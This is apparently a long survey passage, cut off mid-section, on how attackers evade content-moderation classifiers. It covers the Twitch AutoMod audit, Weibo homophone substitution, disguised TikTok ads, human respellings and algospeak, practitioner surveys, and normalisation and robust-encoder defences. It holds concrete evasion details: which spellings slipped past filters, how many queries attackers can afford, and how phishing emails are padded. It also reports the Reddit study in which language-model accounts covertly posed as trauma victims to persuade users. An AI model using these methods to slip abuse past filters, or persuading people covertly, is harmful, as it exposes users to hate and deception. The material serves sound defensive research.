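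The difference matters less if the attacker knows which service a platform uses. They can then revise the text privately, querying that service until the score is very low, and post only the final version. The service is even better for practice than a substitute model, because the same classifier will score the post. The attacker still doesn't know the platform's threshold, but can aim well below any plausible one.

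However, an attacker may have difficulty finding out which service a platform uses. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues found no systematic research on how widely platforms use each one. A platform may also combine the service with its own word lists or models, or send doubtful posts to a human reviewer, as Jigsaw recommended for Perspective. An attacker can't learn about these other checks by querying the service privately.

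A platform's own features can also show attackers the classifier's scores. Hosseini and colleagues noted that publishers could use Perspective to show commenters a toxicity rating as they typed. This could encourage politeness, but it would also let a commenter test different spellings and see each one's score without posting anything.

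## Tests on live platforms

To test a live platform, researchers have to post each message from an account and see what happens to it. Few have done this with text altered to get past a classifier. The most detailed test is *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the live-streaming site Twitch.

Each broadcaster on Twitch has a channel where viewers type messages into a chat. AutoMod, Twitch's machine-learning filter, holds back suspect messages until the broadcaster or a human moderator approves or rejects them. The broadcaster sets how strictly AutoMod filters each kind of content, on a five-point scale.

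### What AutoMod caught

Shukla and colleagues opened channels that only their team could see. One automated account sent messages to the chat, and a second recorded those that appeared. A third received a notice whenever AutoMod held back a message, with the type of hate speech and the words that triggered the decision.

They took just over 107,000 comments from four research collections of hateful and harmless text, and sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025. They don't break down the 300,000, but they sent many of the comments more than once, under different filter settings. The table shows the results with the hate-speech filters at their strictest.

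| Collection | Contents | Hateful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaHate | Texts that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| SBIC | Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written texts, mostly with indirect hate | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Tweets, mostly with indirect hate | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

The 22% figure depends heavily on the mix of texts, since two of the collections focus on hate without slurs. Some of ToxiGen's labels may also be wrong, because Shukla and colleagues selected its texts using another classifier's scores. But AutoMod also missed 81% of the SBIC posts that every annotator had judged offensive, and on DynaHate it flagged harmless texts as often as hateful ones.

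Twitch's AutoMod seems to rely mainly on slurs to detect offensive posts. Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive posts that it had missed and replaced the neutral name of a group with a slur for the same group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. At its middle setting, it also flagged 89.5% of sentences that used sensitive words in an educational or empowering way, which Twitch's rules allow.

As with the commercial services, adversarial edits therefore matter mainly to people who insist on using a particular word.

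### What small edits changed

To test such attacks, Shukla and colleagues chose 50 sensitive words and phrases and had GPT-4o write seven sentences for each. One sentence used the term unchanged. The other six each disguised it differently, using punctuation, spaces, masking symbols, a phonetic spelling, reversed letters, or a combination of methods.

AutoMod flagged all the sentences with unchanged phrases, but only 4% of those with some kinds of edit. For the most notorious slurs, however, it caught every version except the one with reversed letters. Twitch may have prepared specifically for disguised spellings of these words.

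These edits required no access to model weights or scores, and no search for the best word to change. But the 4% detection rate was the lowest among the six methods. Shukla and colleagues also did not test whether people could still read the altered sentences, and a reader who can easily ignore a stray full stop may not recognise a word spelt backwards.

### What it took to send the messages

Twitch allows an ordinary automated account fewer than 20 chat messages every 30 seconds. Shukla and colleagues sent roughly one message every four seconds to stay safely below this limit. At that pace, a single account would need about two weeks to send 300,000 messages nonstop, but only about 25 minutes to send the 350 sentences in the editing test.

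Live chat allows much faster testing than most social networks. An attacker could send 100 queries in about seven minutes, but would need at least a day on a social network that allows at most 100 posts a day.

Twitch repeatedly banned the team's accounts even though they stayed within the rate limit, so the team had to create at least 30, or about one for every 10,000 messages. Each account needed an email address and a phone number, and the team used free online phone numbers, temporary numbers and their own.

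Shukla and colleagues suspect that Twitch's measures against fraud caused the bans. If so, Twitch detected the accounts by their pattern of activity, and the bans don't show how long it would tolerate an account that posts slurs by hand. No other users could see the messages, so none could report them.

Shukla and colleagues compared the list of messages they had sent with their records and found that some had neither appeared in the chat nor reached AutoMod's queue, because Twitch had removed them at an earlier, undocumented stage. Most of these messages contained particular slurs, so this stage probably uses a list of banned words. With AutoMod's filter for race and religion switched off, the earlier stage accounted for 37% of the caught messages targeting Black people, but only 6% of those targeting Jews and 9% of those targeting Muslims.

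### What the auditors could see

Because the auditors ran the channel, they could see which words AutoMod flagged. This is more useful than knowing only that a message was removed, because the sender can work out what to disguise. Someone posting in another person's channel can't see the moderation queue. They can use a second account to check whether a message appears, but if it doesn't, they can't easily tell whether the earlier stage, AutoMod, the channel's own list of banned words or a human moderator stopped it.

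However, any user who opens a channel can see how AutoMod treats messages there, just as the auditors did. The results should also carry over fairly well to other channels, for two reasons. AutoMod judged each message separately, so changing the order of the messages or mixing in harmless ones did not alter its decisions. The filter level also made little difference. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, AutoMod caught 5.3% of hateful texts at the lowest active level and 6.4% at the highest.

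An evader would still face human moderators and viewers in the target channel. AutoMod may also have changed since January 2025, particularly because Shukla and colleagues told Twitch about their findings before publication.

### How long altered posts last

The Twitch audit recorded whether a message appeared, but not how long it would have stayed up in a busy channel. An older experiment on Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, measured how long posts stayed up. For *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (2015), Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert started with 608 posts that censors had already removed.

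Many Chinese characters share a sound, so a writer can replace a banned word with characters that sound nearly the same. The program listed such replacements for each banned word, ranked them by how common their characters were, and picked one at random from the top 20. The random choice was meant to keep censors from blocking the method by adding a few replacements to their list of banned words.

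Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues posted the altered texts on Weibo from several new accounts, reposted unaltered texts for comparison, and checked every minute for up to 48 hours which were still up. The altered posts lasted three times as long, but Weibo eventually removed the same share of both kinds. Most native speakers who read the altered posts understood 99% of them.

The edits therefore delayed removal but did not prevent it. The delay could be enough for someone announcing a protest that evening, but it is much less useful to an advertiser who needs a post to stay up for weeks.

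Human censors probably explain the eventual removals. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese sites to learn which topics the sites censored. They and their assistants wrote 1,200 different posts, according to *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, a summary by PDEL at the University of California, San Diego. About two thirds of the sites used automated review, mostly by matching keywords, but it worked badly. Large numbers of human censors corrected its errors, usually within about a day.

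Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues estimated that their method would add 15 hours of human work a day at Weibo for each banned word. Blocking every possible replacement would avoid that work but also catch about 20 million posts a day, a fifth of the site's total. These results are more than ten years old and concern keyword lists, so they are weak evidence of how well a modern classifier would perform against this method.

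### Disguised text in advertisements

Testers can also submit advertisements to a platform, which reviews them before publication, and withdraw them before anyone sees them. Global Witness' *TikTok still approving election disinformation ads in Ireland* (2024) describes such a test before the Irish general election. The campaign group wrote 14 false statements about voting, such as that people could vote on Facebook. It disguised some letters with digits and special characters, then submitted the statements as short videos of plain text in English and Irish.

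TikTok approved three of the 14 English advertisements and eight of the 14 Irish ones. It had reported having no moderators dedicated to Irish, so switching languages may help an attacker more than altering letters. But Global Witness did not submit undisguised versions for comparison, so the test can't show how many advertisements got through because of the edits. The text was also inside a video, so TikTok's systems first had to read it from the picture.

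Differences between platforms and dates were at least as large as any plausible effect of the edits. In May 2024, Global Witness submitted 16 advertisements containing election disinformation to each of three platforms. X stopped all 16 and suspended the account, YouTube rejected 14, and TikTok approved all 16. Fortune (2024) reports that TikTok approved four of eight in a test before the US election that autumn. Global Witness also reports that TikTok and YouTube passed a test in the UK, but that YouTube had approved all the advertisements in a test in India earlier that year.

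TikTok said that its systems had correctly identified all 16 advertisements behind its failure in May, but that a human moderator had then approved them by mistake, according to Global Witness' *TikTok performed worst in new test of social media platforms’ ability*. An outside tester who sees only the final decision could easily mistake such an error for a failure of the classifier.

TikTok told Global Witness that it may review an approved advertisement again after a certain number of views or after users report it. To test this, the group let one Irish-language advertisement go live. It gave the correct election date, which was harmless but still broke TikTok's ban on political advertising. A single advertisement is too little evidence to judge the later checks.

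### What happens to the accounts

Two other field tests reveal more about accounts than about text. For *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues built a program that logged in to eight platforms through an ordinary web browser and published a post made with AI. It succeeded on all eight, although Facebook and Instagram each suspended it three times first. The researchers suspect that logging in too often caused the suspensions.

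The researchers conclude that the platforms' enforcement is weak, but they posted only the word "test" or a harmless picture or video, and they couldn't interact with other users for ethical and legal reasons. A platform has little reason to act against an account that publishes one harmless post, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to an account that sent dozens of versions of an insult.

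Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They described the results in *Can AI Change Your View?*, a draft they released anonymously. The experiment tested persuasion, and the researchers did not alter the comments to get past a filter.

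The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, and the researchers analysed the 478 that users did not later delete. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that 17% to 18% of the comments in the two more successful versions of the experiment changed the poster's mind, as judged by an award that posters can give, compared with 3% of human comments. It also reports that no forum user raised concerns that AI had written the comments.

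According to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), Reddit's systems shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else. The other 13 went on to post 10 to 15 comments a day, presumably between them, since the total over four months was only about 1,700.

The researchers' description does not show whether Reddit reacted to the wording or to other signs, such as the age of the accounts. But readers' failure to recognise the text as machine-written did not protect the accounts. An attacker who posted test messages from 34 accounts and lost 62% of them in two weeks would have to replace the lost accounts or make do with fewer queries.

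Hidden posts also make test results harder to interpret. DW's *TikTok censoring LGBTQ, Nazi terms in Germany* (2022) reports that German broadcasters found TikTok let users post comments containing certain words but hid those comments from everyone else. The journalists tried 100 words or combinations from several accounts, and 19 failed to appear in at least three attempts, according to Table.Media's *TikTok filters content in Germany* (2022). An attacker who checked only from the posting account would wrongly conclude that other users could see the comment.

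### Why live tests are rare

To choose a platform for their test, Shukla and colleagues surveyed the 43 largest platforms for user-generated content. They needed one where nobody outside the team would see the test messages and that offered advanced, configurable moderation tools, preferably with its own machine-learning models. Only Twitch and Reddit qualified. They chose Twitch because Reddit, though it allows private forums, needs add-ons for machine-learning moderation. On most large platforms, a similar test would expose ordinary users to hate speech.

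The tests may also break a platform's rules. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that their messages violated Twitch's terms of service. In their defence, they cite *Sandvig v. Barr*, a 2020 case in which a US federal judge ruled that violating a website's terms is not a crime. The ruling gives researchers some protection from prosecution in the United States, but it doesn't prevent a platform from banning or suing them.

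Reddit responded to the experiment by banning all the accounts involved. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company was preparing "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers decided not to publish their results formally, and the university said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

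The objections were more about how the study treated people on the forum than about the company's rules. The accounts had posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, and the researchers had not asked the users or moderators for consent. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators said that the lead researcher had received a formal warning. The ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

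The researchers argued that people had to be unaware of the experiment, as they would be of a real manipulator. That argument is weaker for a test of a text classifier, which processes a message the same way whether or not anybody reads it. A private channel is enough for such a test and protects the public from abusive messages. But it also excludes the users who would report those messages, so the test leaves out one of the platform's defences.

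King and colleagues got approval for their experiment from their university's ethics board in advance, and they kept their posts close to what people were already writing to avoid disturbing normal discussion. They also built their own social media site in China, closed to the public, with the same censorship software as real sites. The software company's support staff advised them on how to use the software.

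Researchers can also study a platform's decisions without posting anything. Gummadi, Weber and Dash (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, used the public moderation records of Bluesky, a social network. They compared the labels that its default moderation service gave to posts with the judgements of their own annotators. About 84% of the service's labels were correct, but it found only 22% of the harmful posts in a random sample.

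The match with Twitch's 22% is a coincidence, since the two audits used different material and definitions of harm. The Bluesky figure has the advantage of coming from real users' posts, and most of those users were probably not trying to evade anything. But researchers can't tell from public records what would have happened to the same post with different spelling. To measure that, they have to post both versions.

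## What real evaders do and what practitioners report

In the live tests, researchers chose how to disguise each text. For years, real evaders have respelled words to get past filters, and their posts show which methods they prefer.

### Spellings that people invented

In *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Le, Lee and colleagues extracted more than 600,000 altered words from 18.3 million texts, including Reddit comments, tweets, search queries and comments on news sites. Their program, ANTHRO, looks for words that sound alike but are spelled differently.

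ANTHRO first gives each word a code based on its sound. In the main experiments, it kept the first two letters, dropped the later vowels and replaced each remaining consonant with a digit that similar-sounding letters share. "Democrats" and "demokRATs" both become DE5263. ANTHRO treats look-alike symbols as letters, so "@" counts as an "a". Among the words with the same code, it keeps those that differ from the original by a few characters, or by just one character in the main experiments.

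The 600,000 words are therefore respellings, but not necessarily attempts at evasion. Many are probably typos, and someone who writes "demokRATs" usually wants readers to notice the spelling.

People also alter words differently from attack programs. They stretch them ("dirrrty"), hyphenate them ("de-pres-sion") or use capitals to bring out a second meaning. Le and colleagues generated every version of five common insults that TextBugger could produce, and found that 52% of them had each appeared in comments by at least 50 Reddit users. None of DeepWordBug's versions were used that widely. On news sites, only 7% of TextBugger's versions of some 3,000 offensive words appeared anywhere in 34 million comments.

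To attack a classifier, ANTHRO ranks the words of a text by their effect on the classifier's score, as TextBugger does, and then tries the collection's human spellings of each word. Le and colleagues tested this on classifiers of toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying, built on BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows their results averaged over the three tasks. "Corrected" means that software first tried to undo accents, look-alike letters and misspellings.

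| Source of the altered words | BERT | RoBERTa | BERT, corrected | RoBERTa, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (ANTHRO) | 75% | 85% | 63% | 84% |
| TextBugger | 83% | 79% | 69% | 64% |
| Both together | 89% | 92% | 83% | 91% |

The paper's headline success rates, 83% against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa, are for the combined attack on corrected text. Human spellings alone did slightly worse than TextBugger against BERT and better against RoBERTa. The results differ mainly because this version of BERT ignores capitals, so a spelling like "democRATs" has no effect on it.

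Human spellings have a clearer advantage with readers. Le and colleagues showed people an original text with two altered versions, one from ANTHRO and one from TextBugger, both of which had fooled BERT. Crowd workers judged that ANTHRO's version kept the meaning better 82% of the time, and that it was more likely to have been written by a person 71% of the time. Professional annotators gave similar answers, 75% and 70%. Each figure comes from only about 50 judgements, but preferences this strong are unlikely to be due to chance. Some readers recognised spellings from Reddit or YouTube. TextBugger sometimes turned a word into a different one, such as "dumb" into "dub".

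All these attacks used the classifier's scores to choose which words to change and how. When Le and colleagues replaced randomly chosen words with human-written spellings, Perspective's precision on toxic comments fell only from 0.95 to 0.90 with a quarter of the words altered, and to 0.82 with half. When they chose the words by score and added TextBugger's edits, it fell to 0.12. Real users probably fall somewhere between these cases, because they don't see scores but do know which words are likely to be flagged.

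The same group later turned the collection into a searchable database, which Le, Yiran and colleagues (2023) describe in *CRYPTEXT*. It groups more than two million words, including correctly spelt ones, under more than 400,000 sounds, and a program keeps adding new spellings from Twitter. Moderators can use it to find posts that an ordinary search would miss. In November 2021, 46% of the tweets returned by a search for "vaccine" were negative, compared with 61% when the search included altered spellings. Most tweets with the altered spellings opposed vaccine mandates or questioned the vaccines' safety and effectiveness. Respelling is therefore more common in some groups than in others, and a platform that searches only for the standard word gets an unrepresentative sample of posts.

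### How users settle on a spelling

ANTHRO's collection of the spellings people use doesn't show how they arrived at them. In *#thyghgapp* (2016), Stevie Chancellor and colleagues traced this process on Instagram, which had blocked searches for some hashtags that promote eating disorders and put warnings on others. In 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, they found that users had moved to misspelt versions of the restricted hashtags, and that the misspellings became more elaborate over time. The communities using the misspelt hashtags showed 15% to 30% more participation and support.

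Instagram was restricting particular hashtags, so any misspelling not yet on its list would work. A classifier is harder to get past because it may have learned the altered spelling too, but the users' method is the same in both cases. Somebody tries a spelling, others see that the post is still up, and they copy it. A hashtag also has to be recognisable to the people searching for it, so a spelling that readers can't understand won't spread. The community therefore tests each spelling on both the filter and human readers, and no single member has to send many queries.

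The feedback is poor, however, and users can easily misinterpret it. For the 2023 paper *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, Ella Steen and colleagues interviewed 19 TikTok creators about "algospeak", coded words meant to avoid moderation. The creators mostly had to guess how TikTok's system would treat their videos. If a video with a coded word stays up, its creator doesn't know whether the ordinary word would have got it removed. Some popular codes may therefore have no effect on any classifier.

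Many of these creators also felt that TikTok was restricting acceptable material, for example on LGBTQ topics. A platform that treats every coded spelling as a sign of abuse would penalise them along with spammers and harassers.

### The argument that real attackers don't compute gradients

Users who share evasive spellings don't need access to a model's weights. Apruzzese and colleagues believe that professional attackers don't need it either and mostly rely on guesswork, old tricks and knowledge of their trade.

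Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In a 2023 talk, they said they had found no evidence of a real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients.

This is weak evidence about text on platforms. A report that describes users "tricking" or "getting round" a filter would not match either search term. Most evasion of moderation systems also never becomes an incident report, because nobody files one for a spam comment with a misspelt word. Grosse et al., in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combined earlier reports with newly collected ones and still had only 32 AI security incidents, with important details about the companies and their systems missing. *Position* (2024), a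 paper on how to report such incidents, notes that there is no agreed template for these reports.

The phishing evidence is more direct. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company whose detector compares screenshots of webpages with the websites of well-known brands. The detector sends pages it can't classify with confidence to human analysts. In July 2022 it sent them 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most common targets. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these and stopped once they had found 100 that could conceivably be adversarial examples. The rest of the pages they reviewed were hard to classify for ordinary reasons, such as a brand's new logo.

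Even the 100 suspicious pages used simple methods. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. Some pages combined several methods. None of these methods requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

But the selection of pages favours this result. The analysts' queue contains pages that the detector could not classify confidently. An attack that made the detector confidently classify a phishing page as harmless would have kept that page out of the queue. The researchers also chose the 100 pages by eye, and gradient methods can change an image in ways that people hardly notice. So the sample is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are absent.

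Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that it is extremely hard to tell from a finished page whether its maker used an algorithm or made a good guess. They say the only sure way to find out would be to ask the attacker. In their conference poster, they say that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

Phishing pages also differ from posts in that a phisher can change a logo without changing the message, while a harasser has to change the message's wording. A phisher doesn't need an account on the platform that runs the detector, and may only learn that a page has failed when it appears on a blocklist.

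Phishing emails are closer to posts because they consist largely of text. According to CyberScoop, the security company Egress found that phishers were adding harmless links, random characters and line breaks to emails to mislead filters that analyse language. The most common additions were genuine links to Bank of America and Uber. These additions resemble a universal trigger but are cruder and made by hand. Some of the padding is meant to slow the scan, because some security tools deliver an email before the scan is complete if it takes too long. Egress sells email security, so it has an interest in making such tricks sound widespread, but the methods are plausible and need no knowledge of the model.

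In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied ten months of messages that got past every security layer at five companies and were then reported by their recipients. To analyse them, the researchers had to build a tool that could overcome cloaking, in which a website hides its malicious content from automated visitors. Cloaking keeps the content from reaching the classifier, rather than causing the classifier to misjudge it.

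A phisher who evades a detector must also deceive the people who see the page. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) obtained hundreds of phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector and found that most were poorly made. They then showed a selection to 126 people without telling them that the study was about phishing. Participants easily recognised some, but the best ones deceived almost everyone, including IT experts. An attacker may therefore gain more from making a page convincing than from evading the detector more cleverly.

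### What the competitions add

The 2021 phishing competition, won with only 320 queries, seems to support the same argument. Contestants had to keep each page looking the same, so they changed the underlying code. The two winners, both from the security company Kaspersky, succeeded because they knew a lot about how webpages work.

But the contest rewarded using few queries. Among contestants who fooled every detector on every page, the one with the fewest queries won, and everyone could see the leading scores. The winners had considered copying the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw how few a rival had used. Apruzzese and colleagues think the winners might have gone ahead if the scores had been hidden. The contest therefore shows that experts can succeed with few queries, but not that they would choose to when extra queries carry little penalty.

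A malware competition in 2020 is a better example of a simple method beating a prepared defence. The winning defenders built their detector expecting attackers to query it repeatedly, and it stopped 77% of the submitted malware. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past it and every other detector, mainly by hiding each malicious program inside another program. They needed to know how malware detectors work in general, but not any detector's weights.

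These contests involved code, and hiding one program inside another has no obvious equivalent in text. A person reading a post sees all of it, so a spammer can't bury an advertisement in harmless text without also hiding it from customers.

### What practitioners say about access

Surveys of people who build machine-learning systems can show how often attackers would have the access that published attacks assume. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse et al., 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. Only 4.1% described a system in which outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires. The figure rose to 34.6% when it included every system in which outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could obtain the model.

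They also asked how many queries each system allowed and compared the answers with the number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks require. The remaining 19% of practitioners did not answer.

| Queries | Systems that allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7% | 1 |
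| More than 100,000 | 1% | 0 |
| No limit | 16% | 0 |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few systems have a limit in that range. Most allow either very many queries or very few. An attack that needs 100 queries would be possible against about 29% of the systems, including those with higher limits or no limit. Against the rest, a more efficient attack would help only if it needed well under 100 queries. In *CAMOUFLAGE*, a language model rewrote false claims using ten queries per claim, which many more of the systems would allow.

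The survey covers machine learning in general. The largest groups of respondents worked in healthcare, cybersecurity and the car industry, and about a third were at companies with fewer than 50 employees. A social network doesn't fit the survey's categories well, because anyone with an account can submit text, but only by posting it. The 4.1% figure also excludes attackers who use a substitute model, so it is mainly a reason not to assume white-box access by default.

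### Would practitioners notice an attack?

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about attacks on machine-learning models. Almost none had tested a model against such attacks before releasing it, and none monitored for attacks afterwards. Several misunderstood how the attacks work. In some companies, it was unclear whether the machine-learning team or the security team was responsible for protecting the model.

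If nobody is looking for altered inputs, a lack of reports is weak evidence that they are rare. Mink and colleagues suggest that there may be more attacks than the known cases, and they point to some that did come to light. In one, people impersonated others by deceiving the facial recognition system of Ant Group, a Chinese financial company. Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which practitioners reported evasion attacks on their own systems.

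But the interviews provide little evidence about large platforms. Mink and colleagues recruited freelancers through a hiring website. The freelancers worked on tasks such as forecasting sales, estimating property values and summarizing documents, and none described a job in content moderation. An attacker has little to gain from manipulating a sales forecast, while people try to get past spam filters and hate-speech classifiers every day. Twitch, at least, seems to have prepared for disguised versions of the worst slurs.

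Even a company that monitors its classifier would struggle to tell how an altered post was produced. Someone could have made up "ign0rant", copied it from a list or generated it with a program. Platforms can count misspellings, but they would need other evidence, such as a long series of nearly identical posts, to conclude that someone was searching for a version the classifier would miss.

### Do these attacks matter?

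In July 2022 Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the artificial intelligence team at the security company Sophos, explained on Twitter why adversarial examples were not his team's first priority. Apruzzese and colleagues reprint the discussion that followed. Konstantin Berlin, head of the team, asked why Sophos should concentrate on this threat when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past its detectors. In his view, the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern, not calculating an adversarial example. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale.

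Battista Biggio, a leading researcher on such attacks, replied that the research was meant to make attacks harder and to show people that models often don't learn what their makers expect. He said he and his colleagues wanted to show that some designs were much less secure than others, and had never claimed to defeat a complete antivirus product.

Apruzzese and colleagues think Berlin and Biggio both have a point, because Berlin was thinking of criminals who send out attacks in large numbers and Biggio of someone who prepares a few carefully. Platforms face both kinds of attacker. A single spam post earns very little, so a spammer has to publish thousands, which soon reveals the pattern Berlin describes. A harasser who posts a single insult leaves no such pattern, but also has little need for an algorithm.

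Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris take the sceptical position further in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, from 2023. A robust model still gives the right answer when an attacker has altered the input. Making a model robust is expensive and usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues argue that this isn't worthwhile for many organisations, because an attack is unlikely or the organisation can manage the risk more cheaply in other ways. They accept that some applications do need robust models.

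Their argument that attacks are unlikely doesn't carry over to moderation, where evasion is routine. Their argument that there are cheaper alternatives carries over much better, because a platform can also act on accounts, behaviour and user reports. But it can't rely on these entirely, because when a genuine account posts its first insult, the platform may have only the text to go on.

An anonymous reviewer of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* accepted that defenders can reasonably plan for attackers who can only send queries, but called it unreasonable to depend on a defence that works only as long as attackers don't know about it. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed that defences against fully informed attackers are preferable, but insisted that a defence against the likelier, less informed attacker is still worth having. Their position seems right for platforms, since users quickly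 share what they learn about a filter.

### Automated evasion without gradients

Papers from 2025 and 2026 report no confirmed case of a real attacker using gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of one. It adds that the most practical attacks are blind changes, which require neither knowledge of the model nor queries to it. But it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for both points, so it isn't independent confirmation.

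Attackers who don't use gradients can still automate their attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not use gradients, but suggests that they could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. The same is true for text. If real attackers never compute gradients, that counts against the practicality of HotFlip, GBDA and the search for new triggers, but not of the black-box version of TextBugger, label-only search or rewriting with a language model, none of which needs a gradient from the target.

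Language models also change the economic argument, because they can easily produce a thousand differently worded versions of an advertisement. In 2022, when Apruzzese and colleagues collected their evidence, a spammer needed many hours of writing or some programming skill to do this. Producing varied attacks with no obvious pattern, which Berlin called the expensive part, is now easier. Attackers who choose the easiest method that works may therefore choose differently today.

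Field evidence for such a change is still limited. *EvoHarmBench* tested automated rewriting only in the laboratory, and the machine-written comments in the Reddit experiment weren't meant to get past a filter. If spammers are already rewriting their posts with language models, outsiders would find it hard to tell, because a fluent paraphrase has none of the odd spellings that ANTHRO and CrypText collect.

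## Defences that examine the text

The simplest defence against a disguised word is to undo the disguise before the classifier processes it. Software can delete invisible characters, strip accents from letters and replace look-alike symbols with the letters they imitate. These changes apply only to the copy sent to the classifier, so the post stays as the user typed it.

### Undoing disguised characters

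Le and colleagues tested such corrections one layer at a time in their study of human spellings. Besides TextBugger and ANTHRO, they ran two attacks that depend on unusual characters: VIPER, which adds accents to letters, and a version of DeepWordBug that inserts look-alike symbols. The table shows how often each attack fooled RoBERTa, averaged over toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. The last column adds NeuSpell, a program that corrects misspellings.

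| Attack | No correction | Accents removed | Look-alikes replaced too | Spelling corrected too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 100% | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug | 44% | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| TextBugger | 79% | 79% | 81% | 64% |
| Human spellings (ANTHRO) | 85% | 85% | 87% | 84% |

Removing accents stopped most of VIPER's attacks, and replacing look-alikes stopped nearly all of DeepWordBug's. Neither step helped against TextBugger or human spellings, which can work with ordinary letters alone. All four attacks ran against the corrected classifier, but VIPER and DeepWordBug could not switch to another kind of edit, which a person would do if accents stopped working.

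The list of look-alikes also has to be long. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 12,287 characters in more than 100 scripts and used a model trained on people's judgements to keep only the altered words that people could still read. Accents alone hardly affected a toxicity classifier built on BERT, because BERT's tokeniser removes most of them, but the wider range of look-alikes lowered its performance. Seth and colleagues chose the replacements without feedback from the classifier, so an attacker who could see its scores would probably do better.

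These corrections do no harm to most English speakers' posts, but they can damage text in other languages. Removing the accent from the Spanish word "año" (year) turns it into "ano" (anus), which a toxicity filter may then flag. Some Persian words and many emoji also contain invisible characters, and removing these misspells the words and splits the emoji into parts. A platform can limit the damage by choosing its rules to suit the language of each post.

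### Recognising misspelt words

Misspellings are harder to undo than look-alikes because the software has to guess which word the writer meant. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) put a model that guesses the intended word in front of the classifier. The model represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and the letters in between, in no particular order, so swapping two inner letters doesn't change the representation. They also trained it on words with added, dropped and mistyped letters. In one of their examples, it turns "nicset atcing I have ever witsesed" into "nicest acting i have ever witnessed".

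Changing a single well-chosen character cut the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%. The word recogniser raised accuracy under attack to 75%, recovering about two thirds of the loss. It did better than ordinary spell checkers and better than training the classifier on misspelt texts.

However, a recogniser that makes fewer mistakes does not always give better protection. Pruthi and colleagues found that robustness also depends on the recogniser's "sensitivity", roughly the number of different outputs an attacker can get by misspelling one word in different ways. An attacker who can test edits on the defended classifier needs only one output that misleads it.

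People also misspell words in ways that spelling correctors aren't built to handle. Adding NeuSpell lowered TextBugger's success rate against RoBERTa by 18 points, but it lowered the success rate of misspellings written by people by only 3. Le and colleagues explain that such programs rely on lists of common misspellings or on randomly altered words, which don't cover many spellings that people invent.

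The danger for honest users is a wrong correction. The recogniser in the example learned its vocabulary from film reviews, so it might well change a gamer's nickname or a dialect word into a different word. If the platform uses the corrected text only for classification, most such errors do no harm, but a few could turn a harmless word into an offensive one.

### Encoders that tolerate typos

Instead of correcting a misspelling, a platform can use an encoder that gives the misspelt word nearly the same vector as the correct one. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, describe an encoder from Google that works this way. It replaces the tokeniser and its dictionary, and processes a word in two steps:

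1. It writes each of the word's first 16 characters as a 24-digit binary number, which gives 384 digits in all. Every character in Unicode has such a number, so no word is unknown.
2. A small neural network compresses the 384 digits into a vector of 256 numbers.

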